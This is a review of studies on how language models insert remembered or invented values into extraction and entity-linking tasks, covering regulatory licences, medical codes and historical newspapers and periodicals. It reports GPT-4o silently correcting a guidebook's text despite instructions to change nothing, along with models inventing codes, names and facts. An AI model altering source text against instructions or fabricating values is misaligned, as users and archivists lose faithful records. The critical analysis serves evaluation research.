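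Small models that run on an ordinary computer are still in use, and some supply values for missing fields even when the prompt permits null. Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, tested seven models on licences for American hydropower projects. They cut the licences into 209 overlapping pieces of 1,000 words and asked for 17 fields from each, such as the name of the dam, its county and its minimum flow. One piece of a long licence is unlikely to contain all 17, so null should often be the correct answer.

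The table shows the results when the prompt asked for all the fields at once. Precision and the recall score are calculated from the same matches, so dividing the recall score by precision gives the number of values a system returned per value in the answer key.

| System | Precision | Recall score | Values returned per value in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | 0.211 | 0.975 | 4.6 |
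| Llama, 1 billion | 0.189 | 0.987 | 5.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.210 | 0.950 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.629 | 0.490 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0.697 | 0.575 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.691 | 0.862 | 1.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.586 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| Rule-based program | 0.419 | 0.795 | 1.9 |

The three smallest models over-extracted, returning about five values for every one in the answer key. The larger models over-extracted much less on the same documents.

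Yoon and colleagues treat very high recall by itself as a sign of hallucination. In their results, models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters had recall of 0.929 to 1.000 and precision of 0.151 to 0.432. But a perfect extractor would also have recall of 1.000, so high recall is a warning sign only when precision is low. Llama with 70 billion parameters had fairly high recall, 0.875, but returned only 1.5 values for each value in the answer key.

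The two ranges also come partly from different runs. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a precision of 0.432 and a recall of 0.616 when the prompt grouped the fields by subject. With that prompt, it returned about 1.4 values for each one in the key, down from 4.5. This removed most of its over-extraction, but the model also missed more values.

It is surprising that a model with 0.6 billion weights should find nearly every value in a technical licence. A high recall score would reflect a habit of filling fields if the scoring counted a value as missed only when the model returned null. A wrong answer would then lower precision but not recall, so a model could reach a recall of 1.000 by never leaving a field blank. The ratios in the table would also be somewhat too high.

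Low precision doesn't prove that a model invented values either. The rule-based program in the last row picks words out of the text using patterns and a conventional name finder, so it can't make up a dam, yet more than half of its values didn't match the key. It presumably found real names and numbers and assigned them to the wrong fields, a mistake language models can also make.

The results are also less certain because GPT-4o mini wrote the answer key. Yoon and colleagues told it to accept only values the text explicitly supports, then adjusted the instructions when it rejected too many. If it missed a correct value that another model found, that value counted as an error. This should affect absolute precision more than the difference between small and large models, since all of them were scored against the same key.

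Yoon and colleagues also cite two fields, the mean and peak annual flow, for which every model had an F1 of zero. They see this as systematic hallucination about information that the licences lack. However, if the answer key never contains a value for a field, no output can match it, so F1 would be zero whether a model invented a value for one of the 209 pieces of text or for all of them.

Yoon and colleagues had models answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each field had a value before extracting anything. With this step added, the precision of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.691 to 0.025. A drop this large seems as likely to come from a fault in the procedure as from the model's failure to recognise that a value is missing.

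### Medical codes that do not exist

Invented values are easiest to count when a complete list of valid answers exists. SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of medical concepts, gives each concept a numerical code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to find conditions, procedures and test results in hospital discharge summaries and assign these codes. They counted a code as hallucinated if the current American edition of the catalogue did not contain it.

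Assigning codes to a discharge summary is entity linking, which differs from filling in a birthplace that the text doesn't give. The summary doesn't contain the codes, so a model without access to the catalogue has to recall them. An invented code is therefore a failure to recall a real one rather than a case of leakage. The rate of invented codes still shows how often a model writes an identifier of roughly the right form when it can't produce a real one.

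In different runs, Born and colleagues had the models find the mentions and give their exact character positions, find them and give only the wording, or only supply codes for mentions that were already marked. For each run, they took the 100 mentions that most often led to invented codes and checked whether the same wording had a valid code anywhere in the annotated data.

| Task and model | Invented, share of all codes | Invented, share of distinct codes | Error-prone mentions with a valid code |
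|---|---|---|---|
| Find mentions with positions: GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 19.5% | 50% |
| Find mentions with positions: Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 42.2% | 79% |
| Find mentions with positions: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 55.0% | 81% |
| Find mentions by wording: GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 75% |
| Find mentions by wording: Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 24.9% | 66% |
| Find mentions by wording: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 72% |
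| Mentions supplied: GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 100% |
| Mentions supplied: Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Mentions supplied: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 52.5% | 100% |

Between a tenth and a fifth of all the codes did not exist. The share is higher among distinct codes because real codes recur more often on average than invented ones. The "up to 55%" figure counts each distinct code once, so it overstates the chance that any one code in a record is invented.

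The last column shows the share of the most error-prone mentions that have a valid code in the catalogue. In every run, at least half of them did, so models do not invent codes only when they pick out a phrase that has none. The 100% in the bottom rows follows from the design, since the supplied mentions came from the annotated data. The other figures may be too low, because a phrase can have a valid code that the annotators never needed.

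Many of these mentions were routine abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell). The models presumably saw these terms often in training but did not learn their codes. They invented only slightly more codes for rare concepts than for common ones.

The codes offer some evidence of how the models produced them. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, calculated from the others to detect copying errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the marked mentions, 52.5% of its distinct codes did not exist and 51.5% broke the catalogue's formatting rules, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. No edition can have contained a code that breaks these rules, so the model can't have memorised it in that form, though it may have remembered most of a real code and got a digit wrong.

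Other errors look more like recall. When the models had no list of candidates to choose from, between 3.6% and 4.7% of their distinct codes were real but withdrawn, which suggests that the models had learned these codes from older material. GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests. For MCV, it gave a correct LOINC code on one occasion and a LOINC code for tumour size on another.

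Checking whether a code exists misses most of the errors. With the mentions supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the expected code 45.3% of the time and an invented one 13.6% of the time. In the remaining 41.1% of cases it gave a real code that did not match the answer key, though some of these may be defensible. Born and colleagues revised the key using a competing system sold by their employer, Emtelligent, and acknowledge that this favours their product. This objection applies less to the rates of invented codes, since anyone can look a code up in the catalogue.

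### Answer keys that hide leakage

Some scoring methods would not count "Portsmouth" as an error. Feng and colleagues measure field accuracy as recall, so an output with the four supported values for Dickens gets full marks whether or not it adds a birthplace. They acknowledge that a model could return many extra fields and still score well. This matters in their benchmark because the schemas are generally larger than the correct outputs, and some have more than 2,000 fields, so a model has many opportunities to add something that the image does not show.

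A stricter scoring formula doesn't help if the answer key contains the unsupported value. Zhang and colleagues ran several extraction systems on the business documents they had not generated themselves, and accepted a value as a candidate answer when all the systems agreed. People reviewed only the cases that remained in doubt. Suppose a filing by a famous company never mentions where its headquarters are. Every system might supply the right city from its training data, and their agreement would put it in the key. An extractor that correctly returned null would then lose points.

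Zhang and colleagues chose systems from different families because related models share mistakes, but models from every family may have learned the same well-known fact and may return it even when the document does not contain it. The answer key also lists a source page for each value, which should expose some of these cases. The risk is lower for scanned forms because a person checked every field, but models also misread and invent names when they work from page images.

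Even a sound answer key can't distinguish a value that the model remembered from one that it guessed. Of these results, only the check digits and withdrawn codes in the medical study help to tell them apart. The résumés that Ferguson and colleagues collected describe fictional people, so any invented detail about a person's life has to be a guess. Their loan agreements involve companies such as Disney, Boeing and IBM, about which a model can remember a great deal. Ferguson and colleagues did not report the values returned for blank fields in each group, which would have let readers compare how models fill gaps about fictional people and well-known companies.

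## Why do obscure people and places fail differently from famous ones?

When a burial notice gives no birthplace and the model adds one, it will usually be right for Dickens, because the model can recall it from training, and wrong for an obscure person like Josiah Pelling, because it is only a guess. A collection of thousands of notices will include far more people like Pelling than like Dickens.

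A test full of famous people can therefore make an extractor look better than it is, if the answer key accepts true values that are not in the text. The difference can also distort the data. Birthplaces would appear mostly for people who already have biographies, and a historian might conclude that newspapers printed birthplaces only for the famous.

Many people in an archive fall between Dickens and Pelling in fame. They appear in the training data, but far less often than a better-known person or place with a similar name. Given one of these names, a model can also return the better-known person or place. Researchers have measured parts of this contrast, mostly in tasks other than extraction.

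| What the model may do | Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add a true fact that the text lacks | Famous | Inference for extraction, though models do recall more about popular subjects |
| Keep to the text because no memory competes with it | Obscure | Inference for extraction, with mixed support from knowledge conflicts |
| Return a better-known neighbour | Obscure | Measured in entity linking and question answering |
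| Guess | Obscure or non-existent | Measured in closed-book queries |

Archives would benefit if models kept to the text more closely when its subject was obscure. Many models did give fewer memorised answers about rarely mentioned countries, but most of the commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed the text almost every time, however popular the subject. A model will therefore probably report Pelling's occupation as stated, and Dickens's almost as reliably. Its handling of the two notices should differ mainly where the text is silent or ambiguous.

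### Names in old music periodicals

*KE-MHISTO* (Graciotti, Piano and colleagues, 2025) tested entity linking on periodicals that mention many musicians few people now remember. The test set has 875 English sentences from 1823 to 1900 and 533 Italian sentences from 1866 to 1921. Language students marked 4,801 names and matched them to Wikidata where they could. About 30% of the English names and 28% of the Italian ones had no Wikidata entry, so the right answer for them was NIL.

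In the English sentences, 55% of the women and 27% of the men had no entry. In the Italian sentences, the figures were 50% and 28%. Errors caused by missing entries will therefore affect women more than men.

Two general models were given a sentence and a name from it, and asked for the title of the matching Wikipedia page. A second test used a prompt that allowed the answer "NIL".

| Model and language | F1 without NIL | F1 with NIL | Share of NIL cases found | Share of NIL answers that were right |
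|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, English | 0.44 | 0.60 | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, Italian | 0.33 | 0.51 | 73% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 0.51 | 0.61 | 35% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Italian | 0.38 | 0.48 | 36% | 67% |

With one answer per name, F1 is the share of names that the model got right. Correct NILs account for the whole improvement. GPT-4o mini found 61% of the English NIL cases, or about 18% of all the names, while its score rose by 16 points. So the option to answer NIL didn't help it identify the names that do have entries, and it linked slightly fewer of them correctly.

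Llama gave NIL sparingly and was usually right when it did, but it missed about two-thirds of the names without an entry. By the same arithmetic, about 58% of each model's English links were correct, and in Italian GPT-4o mini did slightly better than Llama, with about 50% against 45%. These figures don't support Graciotti and colleagues' suggestion that Llama's sparing use of NIL might suit users who want reliable links.

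The next table shows F1 by name popularity, measured by page views on Wikipedia and its sister sites. WNED-WIKI is a benchmark of modern Wikipedia text with a distribution of name popularity similar to that of the English periodicals.

| Collection and model | 10th percentile | 20th | 50th | 80th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English periodicals, GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| English periodicals, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
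| WNED-WIKI, GPT-4o mini | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| WNED-WIKI, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Both models scored zero on names in the periodicals up to the 50th percentile of popularity, yet they did well on the least popular names in WNED-WIKI, so low popularity can't be the only cause of the failures. The models probably saw the Wikipedia pages behind WNED-WIKI in training, whereas the periodicals have old wording and scanning errors. Names with scanning errors were also more common among the wrong links than the right ones.

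The zeros in the table cannot mean that the models failed on half of the names. Without the NIL option, Llama scored 0.51 even though 30% of the names had no entry, so it must have correctly linked about 73% of the names that had one. If it had failed on the less popular half of those, it could have linked at most 50%. Either the percentiles do not divide the names evenly or the researchers calculated these scores differently. The table is good evidence that obscure names are harder to link, but it does not reliably show how many the models get wrong.

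*Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (Boscariol, Bulla and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test on much the same English sentences, found low scores rather than zeros. It asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to both find and link the names, and left out names with no entry. For subjects with at most 20 statements in Wikidata, the best F1 was about 19%. In one error, both GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama model linked the "Teatro Santo Augustino in Genoa" to the better-known Teatro Carlo Felice in the same city.

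### A musician of 1630 and a man born in 1983

According to an 1824 periodical, Fabio Constantini was active around 1630 and became choirmaster at Loreto. BLINK, a specialised linking program, matched him to Claudio Constantini, who was born in 1983. In *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking*, Graciotti, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent such errors with two filters. One removes candidates whose date, usually of birth, is later than the document's, and the other removes those of the wrong type, such as a building when the name belongs to a person.

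They also measured popularity bias by counting how often a system chose a more popular entry over a less popular one. The results below are for the English periodicals. The BLINK results are for the version without its final re-ranking step, because that version gave the best result.

| System | More popular entry chosen | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GENRE, which generates the title of an entry | 16% | 0.41 |
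| BLINK | 11% | 0.52 |
| BLINK with date and type filters | 8% | 0.54 |
| BLINK with filters and a NIL rule | 3% | about 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, NIL allowed | 5% | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini, NIL allowed | 6% | 0.60 |

The filters alone made little difference. In the version of BLINK with re-ranking, the share of more popular choices stayed at 10% and F1 rose only from 0.53 to 0.54. This makes sense if the right person has no entry, because removing the man born in 1983 moves the next wrong candidate to the top. A date filter also cannot remove a famous person who lived at the same time as the right one.

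The large gain came from the NIL rule, which returns NIL unless the best candidate scores clearly above the average of the others. Popularity bias fell partly because a system that gives fewer links has fewer chances to choose a famous entry. But the rule can also return NIL for names that do have an entry, and such cases made up about 69% of the remaining errors on these periodicals. The type filter also benefited from labels supplied by human annotators, which an archive would not normally have.

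The two general models chose a more popular entry about half as often as BLINK did, which Graciotti and colleagues attribute to the models' much larger training data. Both models were still right more often about popular names than about obscure ones. Some of their wrong links were to people with different names. For example, Llama linked Giovanni Furno, a musician born in 1748, to Antonio Maria Vegliò, who was born in 1938.

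### Choosing from a list of candidates

The general models in these tests had to produce an entry's title from memory. Santini, van Erp and Alam (2026), in *It's All About the Confidence*, instead gave a language model a list to choose from. A smaller model called BELA retrieves the Wikidata entries that best fit the name and the sentence it appears in, and a lookup table adds each entry's description, type and earliest date. The language model then judges whether any entry is an exact match. If none is, the result is NIL. Otherwise, the model picks the matching entry in response to a separate prompt.

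On the music periodicals, this method reached an F1 of 0.70 in both English and Italian. It used Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, about a third as many as the Llama model that had scored 0.61 and 0.48. Much of the difficulty with obscure names therefore seems to be recalling the right entry, since a model can do better when it only has to recognise it. The filtered version of BLINK still scored higher in English, but it used the annotators' type labels.

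The title refers to a version that uses the language model only when BELA's confidence is low. This helped on some newspaper collections but lowered the scores on the music periodicals, to 0.67 in English and 0.63 in Italian. Santini and colleagues explain that this version can skip the language model on names where it would have corrected BELA. Obscure musicians are a likely case, because if BELA confidently matches one to the wrong person, the language model doesn't check the match.

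Asking separately whether a name has no entry (NIL) helped most where many names had none. In the NewsEye newspapers, where 43% of names are NIL, the separate question raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.56 in German and from 0.59 to 0.65 in French. With a single prompt, the model tended to pick a candidate instead of answering NIL. But in classical commentaries where only 2% of names are NIL, the separate question lowered the French F1 from 0.64 to 0.57, because it gave the model more chances to reject a correct entry.

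Whether NIL is the correct answer can also change over time. The researchers examined 100 supposed errors from their four collections and found that 18 were correct, mainly because the answer key had NIL for a name that does have an entry. They attribute this partly to Wikidata's growth since the texts were annotated. A musician who had no entry one year may have one the next, even though the periodical hasn't changed.

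These tests all used language models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well recognise more of the names. The scores are better evidence of the kinds of error to expect than of how often current models make them.

### When a wrong link becomes a wrong record

These linking results do not measure leakage, because linking requires outside knowledge. A model that chooses the wrong Constantini has misidentified someone, but it has not put a remembered fact in a field reserved for the text. A linking score of 0.60 therefore does not imply that 40% of extracted values would be unsupported.

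Linking errors still matter to extraction because software often copies facts from the linked entry into the record. A wrong link could give the choirmaster of 1630 a birth year of 1983.

A schema can also require linking without anyone intending it. A review from 1824 mentions "a quartet from Naumann", and Wikipedia lists more than 30 people and things of that name. If the schema has a field for the composer's full name, the model can either return only the surname or work out which Naumann is meant. Adding a first name is linking, even if the output contains no Wikidata number. The same happens with fields for the modern name of a town or the city in which a theatre stood.

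Judging from the linking results, a model would probably favour the better-known Naumann in such a field. Substitution should be less common where the text gives the complete value. The models that replaced Genoa's Teatro Sant'Agostino had to supply a Wikipedia title, but an extractor could have copied the theatre's name from the sentence.

### Popular wrong answers

Closed-book questions show what models produce without a document to read, so the results are mainly relevant to fields that the text leaves blank. For *KE-MHISTO*, Graciotti and colleagues asked several models which city the Teatro Margherita belonged to. The answer was Genoa, but every model answered Bari, which also has a Teatro Margherita. The question gave no clue as to which theatre it meant, so the error shows a preference for one namesake rather than a failure to use evidence.

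Models can also get obscure facts about famous people wrong. When the same researchers asked who made the opera composer Giacomo Meyerbeer a court composer in 1813, every model named the King of Prussia. The correct answer was the Grand Duke of Hesse-Darmstadt. In an extraction task, a model might therefore fill in the correct birthplace for Dickens but a plausible, false name for his first employer.

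In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in thousands of questions about films, songs and basketball players. They measured a subject's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Roughly 40 to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, depending on the topic, were more popular than the right one. If a model drew its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the right ones, about half would be more popular, so the lower end of this range is not evidence of a bias toward popular answers.

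The medians below cover only the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

| Question | Popularity of the right answer | Popularity of GPT-3.5's answer | Distinct answers among the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 21 | 5 | 79% |
| Who performed this song? | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 75 | 186 | 13% |

GPT-3.5 clearly favoured popular wrong answers only for birthplaces, where it was also least accurate and kept returning the same cities. This result is the closest parallel to Pelling's empty birthplace field, and "London" would be this kind of guess. For films, the typical wrong answer was less popular than the right one. The model also made a different kind of error with films and songs, naming someone closely associated with the work, such as the producer instead of the director.

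In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied the popularity of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions while keeping the right one fixed. They conclude that all 22 open models they tested favour popular wrong answers. Their most striking correlations come from the "popular trap" setting, where every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so any mistake counts as a popular choice, even a random one.

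Accuracy is a fairer test. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B got 44.9% right with ordinary wrong options and 45.5% with popular ones. Larger commercial models did worse with the popular options, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Popular wrong options can therefore mislead a capable model, but the effect is much smaller than the correlations suggest.

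Abdallah and colleagues also included questions whose right answer was "None of the above", the closest equivalent in their test to returning a null. The 22 models chose it only 11% of the time. They chose the most popular name 34% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each of the two obscure names. The main problem was therefore that the models rarely rejected all the names, and their preference for the famous one was modest by comparison.

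### Facts about things that do not exist

Newer models also recall more about popular subjects than about obscure ones. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject, or to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. Another model then compared the facts with Wikipedia and other web pages to score precision and recall.

Each cell gives three figures, for subjects with fewer than 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more statements in Wikidata. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 invented subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait".

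| Model | Precision, from least to most popular | Recall score, from least to most popular | Invented subjects given facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76%, 75%, 79% | 24%, 29%, 39% | 22 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51%, 51%, 63% | 26%, 28%, 36% | 43 of 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51%, 53%, 54% | 8%, 6%, 8% | 91 of 100 |

For GPT-5.4, a subject's popularity affected how much the model could recall far more than how often it was right. An extractor based on it would have more true facts to add from memory about Dickens than about a minor novelist. Llama 4 Scout recalled little about anyone, so popularity hardly mattered. Even the least popular subjects here have a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so they are far better documented than most people in a burial register.

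One of the errors again seems to draw on a more famous subject. Asked about the Donald L. Conner House, GPT-5.4 said that the architect Bruce Goff designed it and that it was in Norman, Oklahoma, where Goff had taught. The reference pages contradicted both claims. The answer gives the kind of details expected for an American house of architectural interest, and it might convince a reader who knew Goff's work.

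The invented subjects are closer to Pelling, since no model can have learned anything about them. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 78 of the 100 but produced 213 facts about the other 22. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied facts for fewer subjects than Llama 4 Scout, but it wrote about 45 facts for each, compared with Llama's 7. DeepSeek would therefore look safer than Llama in a count of affected records but worse in a count of invented values.

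In a set of real subjects sorted by type, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 in any other group. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that safety training may be the reason. If the same pattern holds in extraction, Pelling's birthplace is more likely to stay empty than the founding date of an equally obscure village. But a burial notice also shows that Pelling existed and was a schoolmaster, which may make the model more likely to guess than a bare name would.

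## How reliable is extraction from historical texts, and what may be inferred from them?

The notices for Dickens and Pelling use modern spelling and contain no misprints, which is rare in real newspapers of the period. Libraries also convert page images into text with recognition software that misreads letters. A model that receives this text needs outside knowledge, such as how people used to spell and which surnames were common, to work out what was printed. Historians who want a model to read old texts well therefore cannot forbid outside knowledge, but they disagree about how much of it may enter the record.

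### Old spelling, misread letters and relative dates

Portuguese had no fixed spelling until the early twentieth century. *Generative LLMs and history research* (Olival, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects the *Parish Memories*, reports that priests wrote between 1758 and 1761 in answer to a royal questionnaire. The word "Assunção" (Assumption) appears in 20 spellings, and the letter R can stand for the number 40.

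Historical texts also contain text recognition errors. A 1920 legal notice in Opitz, Ehrmann and colleagues (2026), *Overview of HIPE-2026*, has ".ennessee" and "the 6tU. day of January". The long s in older print looks like an f, so a sentence in Tudor, Megyesi and Östling (2025), *Prompting the Past*, has "anti-federalifm".

Féral, Chazalon and Puren (2025), in *Producing Structured Data from Historical Sources*, measured how text recognition errors affect extraction. They used a model with eight billion weights to extract names and page numbers from five pages of the French Senate's index for 1931, first from raw recognition output and then from hand-corrected text. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.89 for the raw output and 0.93 for the corrected text, and every page improved. The pages were well-digitised printed lists, so recognition errors may reduce accuracy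 more in other sources. The score also gives little information about invented entries, because it rates how closely each extracted entry matches the corresponding entry in the answer key.

Some names are no longer familiar to modern readers. For example, a Swiss newspaper of 1928 reports from Philippopoli, now Plovdiv in Bulgaria. Relative dates are difficult because they depend on when the text was written. In a notice of 14 June 1870, "the 4th inst." (short for "instant", the current month) means 4 June, and "the 4th ult." would mean 4 May. But newspapers often copied items from one another. If a paper of 2 July reprinted a letter of 28 June, "the 4th inst." would still mean 4 June, but an extractor that counted from the newspaper's date would return 4 July.

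### Finding names in old print

In *NER4all or Context is All You Need* (2025), Hiltmann, Dröge and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a 1921 Baedeker travel guide to Berlin. The model had to repeat each page exactly and put tags around people, places and organisations. With bare instructions it reached an F1 of 0.81, the same as flair, a conventional program trained on modern German. Adding a description of the guidebook and its period, along with some common prompting techniques, raised the model's score to 0.87 with German instructions and 0.88 with English ones. Most of the gain came from finding more names.

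Hiltmann and colleagues attribute the improvement to historical knowledge that the description activates in the model. That is plausible, but their prompts with historical context also seem to have included labelling notes, for instance that restaurants count as organisations. Such notes could raise the score without activating any knowledge of Berlin in 1921.

General models score lower than programs trained on the same kind of text. Zhang and Colavizza (2025), in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models*, ran DeepSeek-V3 on 13 sets of newspapers and classical commentaries in five languages. Specialised systems had scored higher on 12 of them. On one set of French newspapers, the specialised system scored 0.81 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.60, counting only names with exactly the right boundaries and type.

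Adding one worked example to the prompt raised DeepSeek's average F1 from 0.43 to between 0.55 and 0.56, depending on how the researchers chose the example. On the German commentaries, one randomly chosen example raised F1 from 0.24 to 0.67. The commentaries use unusual labels, such as "scope" for a volume number, so the model probably learned the labelling rules from the example rather than anything about the texts' history.

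Olival and colleagues had a similar experience with the parish reports. They got their best results from Albertina, a model trained on European Portuguese that labels existing words and does not generate text, but they give no scores. They attribute the results to such a model's use of the words on both sides of each name, and consider the freedom to generate a disadvantage when the output must follow the text strictly. The general models in the German and Italian studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

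These scores are a poor guide to how often models invent names. GPT-4o tended to correct apparent mistakes in the guidebook despite instructions to change nothing. Hiltmann and colleagues therefore searched the page for near matches, allowing one wrong character in five, and accepted any overlap with a name of the right type, so a silently corrected name counts as right.

Zhang and Colavizza did the opposite and discarded every name they could not find in the text. This counts a corrected spelling as a missed name and removes invented names without lowering precision. Their prompt also told the model "Do not return an empty list", reasoning that every passage has some names. A model that found none still had to return something, and if it made up a name, that name did not count as an error.

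### Corrected names and invented ones

Tudor and colleagues counted the names that models returned but that did not appear in the text. They tested ten models with at most 13 billion weights on newspapers in English, French and German, asking about one sentence and one type of name at a time. Six models gave unusable output, often by repeating parts of the prompt. The table shows the results for the two models that they analysed in detail.

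| | T0++ | Aya 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers returned | 76,999 | 93,937 |
| Answers not in the sentence | 49.7% | 11.0% |
| The same, when told not to change the text | 50.0% | 8.8% |

Tudor and colleagues call all these answers hallucinations, but their examples are very different. T0++ returned "John Quincy Adams" for a sentence about anti-federalism that names nobody. The sentence evidently comes from the early American republic, so the model may have produced a politician it associated with the subject. The model also returned "13 and 14 June" for a sentence about a patient in a Moscow hospital that gives no date.

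The farmer "A. C. MATTEE.SON", however, came back as "A. C. Matteson", which is almost certainly his name, and an archive that allows corrections would accept it. The 49.7% also includes small copying errors, modernised spellings, words translated into English and leftover pieces of the prompt, so it is an upper limit on how often T0++ invented a name. The true figure could be much lower.

Correction can explain few of the added times and dates, however. The answer key contains only 851 times and dates, while T0++ returned 12,247 that were not in the sentence. Even if it had altered every real one, more than 11,000 would remain. Some of these were probably pieces of the prompt, but the number fits the tendency Tudor and colleagues describe for a model to give an answer when it should give none. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the rates do not carry over to recent ones.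 It is still difficult to tell a repair from an invention with recent models, because a program that compares strings treats "Matteson" and "John Quincy Adams" alike.

### Who was where?

HIPE-2026, a competition with 17 teams, moved from finding names to judging whether a person was ever at a given place, which often must be inferred from the text. The organisers had already marked the people and places, and each system judged up to 16 person-place pairs per document.

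For the relation "at", the system decides whether the person had been at the place at any time before publication. TRUE means the text contains explicit evidence, PROBABLE means the context makes the person's presence a plausible inference, and FALSE means there is no evidence or the text contradicts the claim. For a second relation, "isAt", the system decides whether the person was there within roughly the month before publication, and the only labels are TRUE and FALSE.

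FALSE is therefore closer to a missing value than to a denial. A database that recorded it as "was never in this town" would contain claims that the newspaper does not support.

The PROBABLE label rests on interpretation as abduction, the theory that readers understand a text by assuming whatever best explains why someone would sensibly have written it. In *CLEF HIPE-2026* (2026), Opitz, Raclé and colleagues apply this theory to an article about a scout camp at Clear Pond in South Carolina, where Colonel Gruenwald, commander of Myrtle Beach Air Force Base, gave a speech at the campfire. Gruenwald gets TRUE for the base and for Clear Pond, although no sentence states outright that he went to Clear Pond. He gets PROBABLE for the town of Myrtle Beach and FALSE for Conway, a town the article mentions only to explain where Clear Pond is.

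The HIPE-2026 organisers want annotators to judge from the text alone, but this instruction cannot exclude all outside knowledge. In an example on the *Tasks & Data* page, a general commands the garrison at Philippopoli and receives the label TRUE for Bulgaria. The article never states which country the town is in, so the annotator had to know that already.

### The Putnam County notice

A notice in the *Putnam County Herald* of 29 January 1920 shows how much careful annotators infer from a text. L. F. Miller, the sheriff, announces that he will sell D. Rittenberry's house and lot at the courthouse door in Cookeville, Tennessee. Rittenberry owes P. L. Ramsey money under a court judgment, and Tom Scarlett, the Putnam County court clerk, issued the bill of sale on 6 January. The lot borders J. R. Watson's land. Opitz and colleagues explain the labels for this notice pair by pair.

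| Person and place | Ever there? | There recently? | Annotators' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, Putnam County | TRUE | TRUE | He signs as sheriff |
| Scarlett, Putnam County | TRUE | TRUE | He had to be there to issue the bill of sale |
| Scarlett, Cookeville | FALSE | FALSE | He could have worked at another courthouse |
| Watson, Tennessee | TRUE | TRUE | He owns land next to the lot |
| Rittenberry, Putnam County | TRUE | FALSE | His land is there, but a lawsuit does not require his presence |
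| Ramsey, Tennessee | PROBABLE | TRUE | He won the judgment, but might be a creditor from another state |

Filling in even the first row requires working out who "I" is. The notice begins in the first person, and only the signature at the end shows that the writer is Miller, although Scarlett's name is closer to the pronoun.

The label for Watson is hard to defend. TRUE is supposed to require explicit evidence, and the notice contains no information about where Watson was. He might have inherited the land and lived in another state, which is the same doubt that led to Ramsey being labelled only PROBABLE. Teams labelled Watson as not recently in Tennessee in 78% of their submitted predictions. The annotators counted this as an error, but it is the better answer on a strict reading of the notice.

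The annotators were unsure whether Ramsey had ever been in Tennessee, yet they marked him as there recently, reasoning that if he was in the state at all, he probably lived in the county. The second label therefore depends on the first, and a historian who used only the "isAt" column would list Ramsey as present in Tennessee in January 1920, with no sign of doubt.

For Scarlett and Cookeville, the predictions split into 36% TRUE, 36% PROBABLE and 29% FALSE. Cookeville is the seat of Putnam County, so the county's court clerk very likely worked there. A model that used this fact could correctly answer PROBABLE about Scarlett, but the annotators' rule would count the answer as an error because the notice does not support it. As with "Portsmouth" in the Dickens record, the answer would draw on outside knowledge, although here the text does contain the place name. The predictions do not show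 whether the systems used such knowledge or relied only on the two names appearing in the same short notice.

The organisers' other examples show that the rules are hard to apply consistently. An archbishop of Sofia who had just sent a telegram of thanks on behalf of the Bulgarian people counts as having been in Bulgaria at some time, but not recently. Watson counts as recently present on much weaker evidence. The colonel's campfire speech, given in late March, counts as recent in an article that Opitz and colleagues date to 6 June, about ten weeks later, so either the date or the label must be wrong.

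In a pilot with 119 pairs, agreement among three annotators ranged from 0.7 to 0.9 for "at" and from 0.4 to 0.9 for "isAt". These values are Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Some of the errors counted in the scores may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

### Scores on newspapers and on Rabelais

The competition used balanced accuracy, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. For "at", it is:

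Balanced accuracy = (share of TRUE pairs found + share of PROBABLE pairs found + share of FALSE pairs found) / 3

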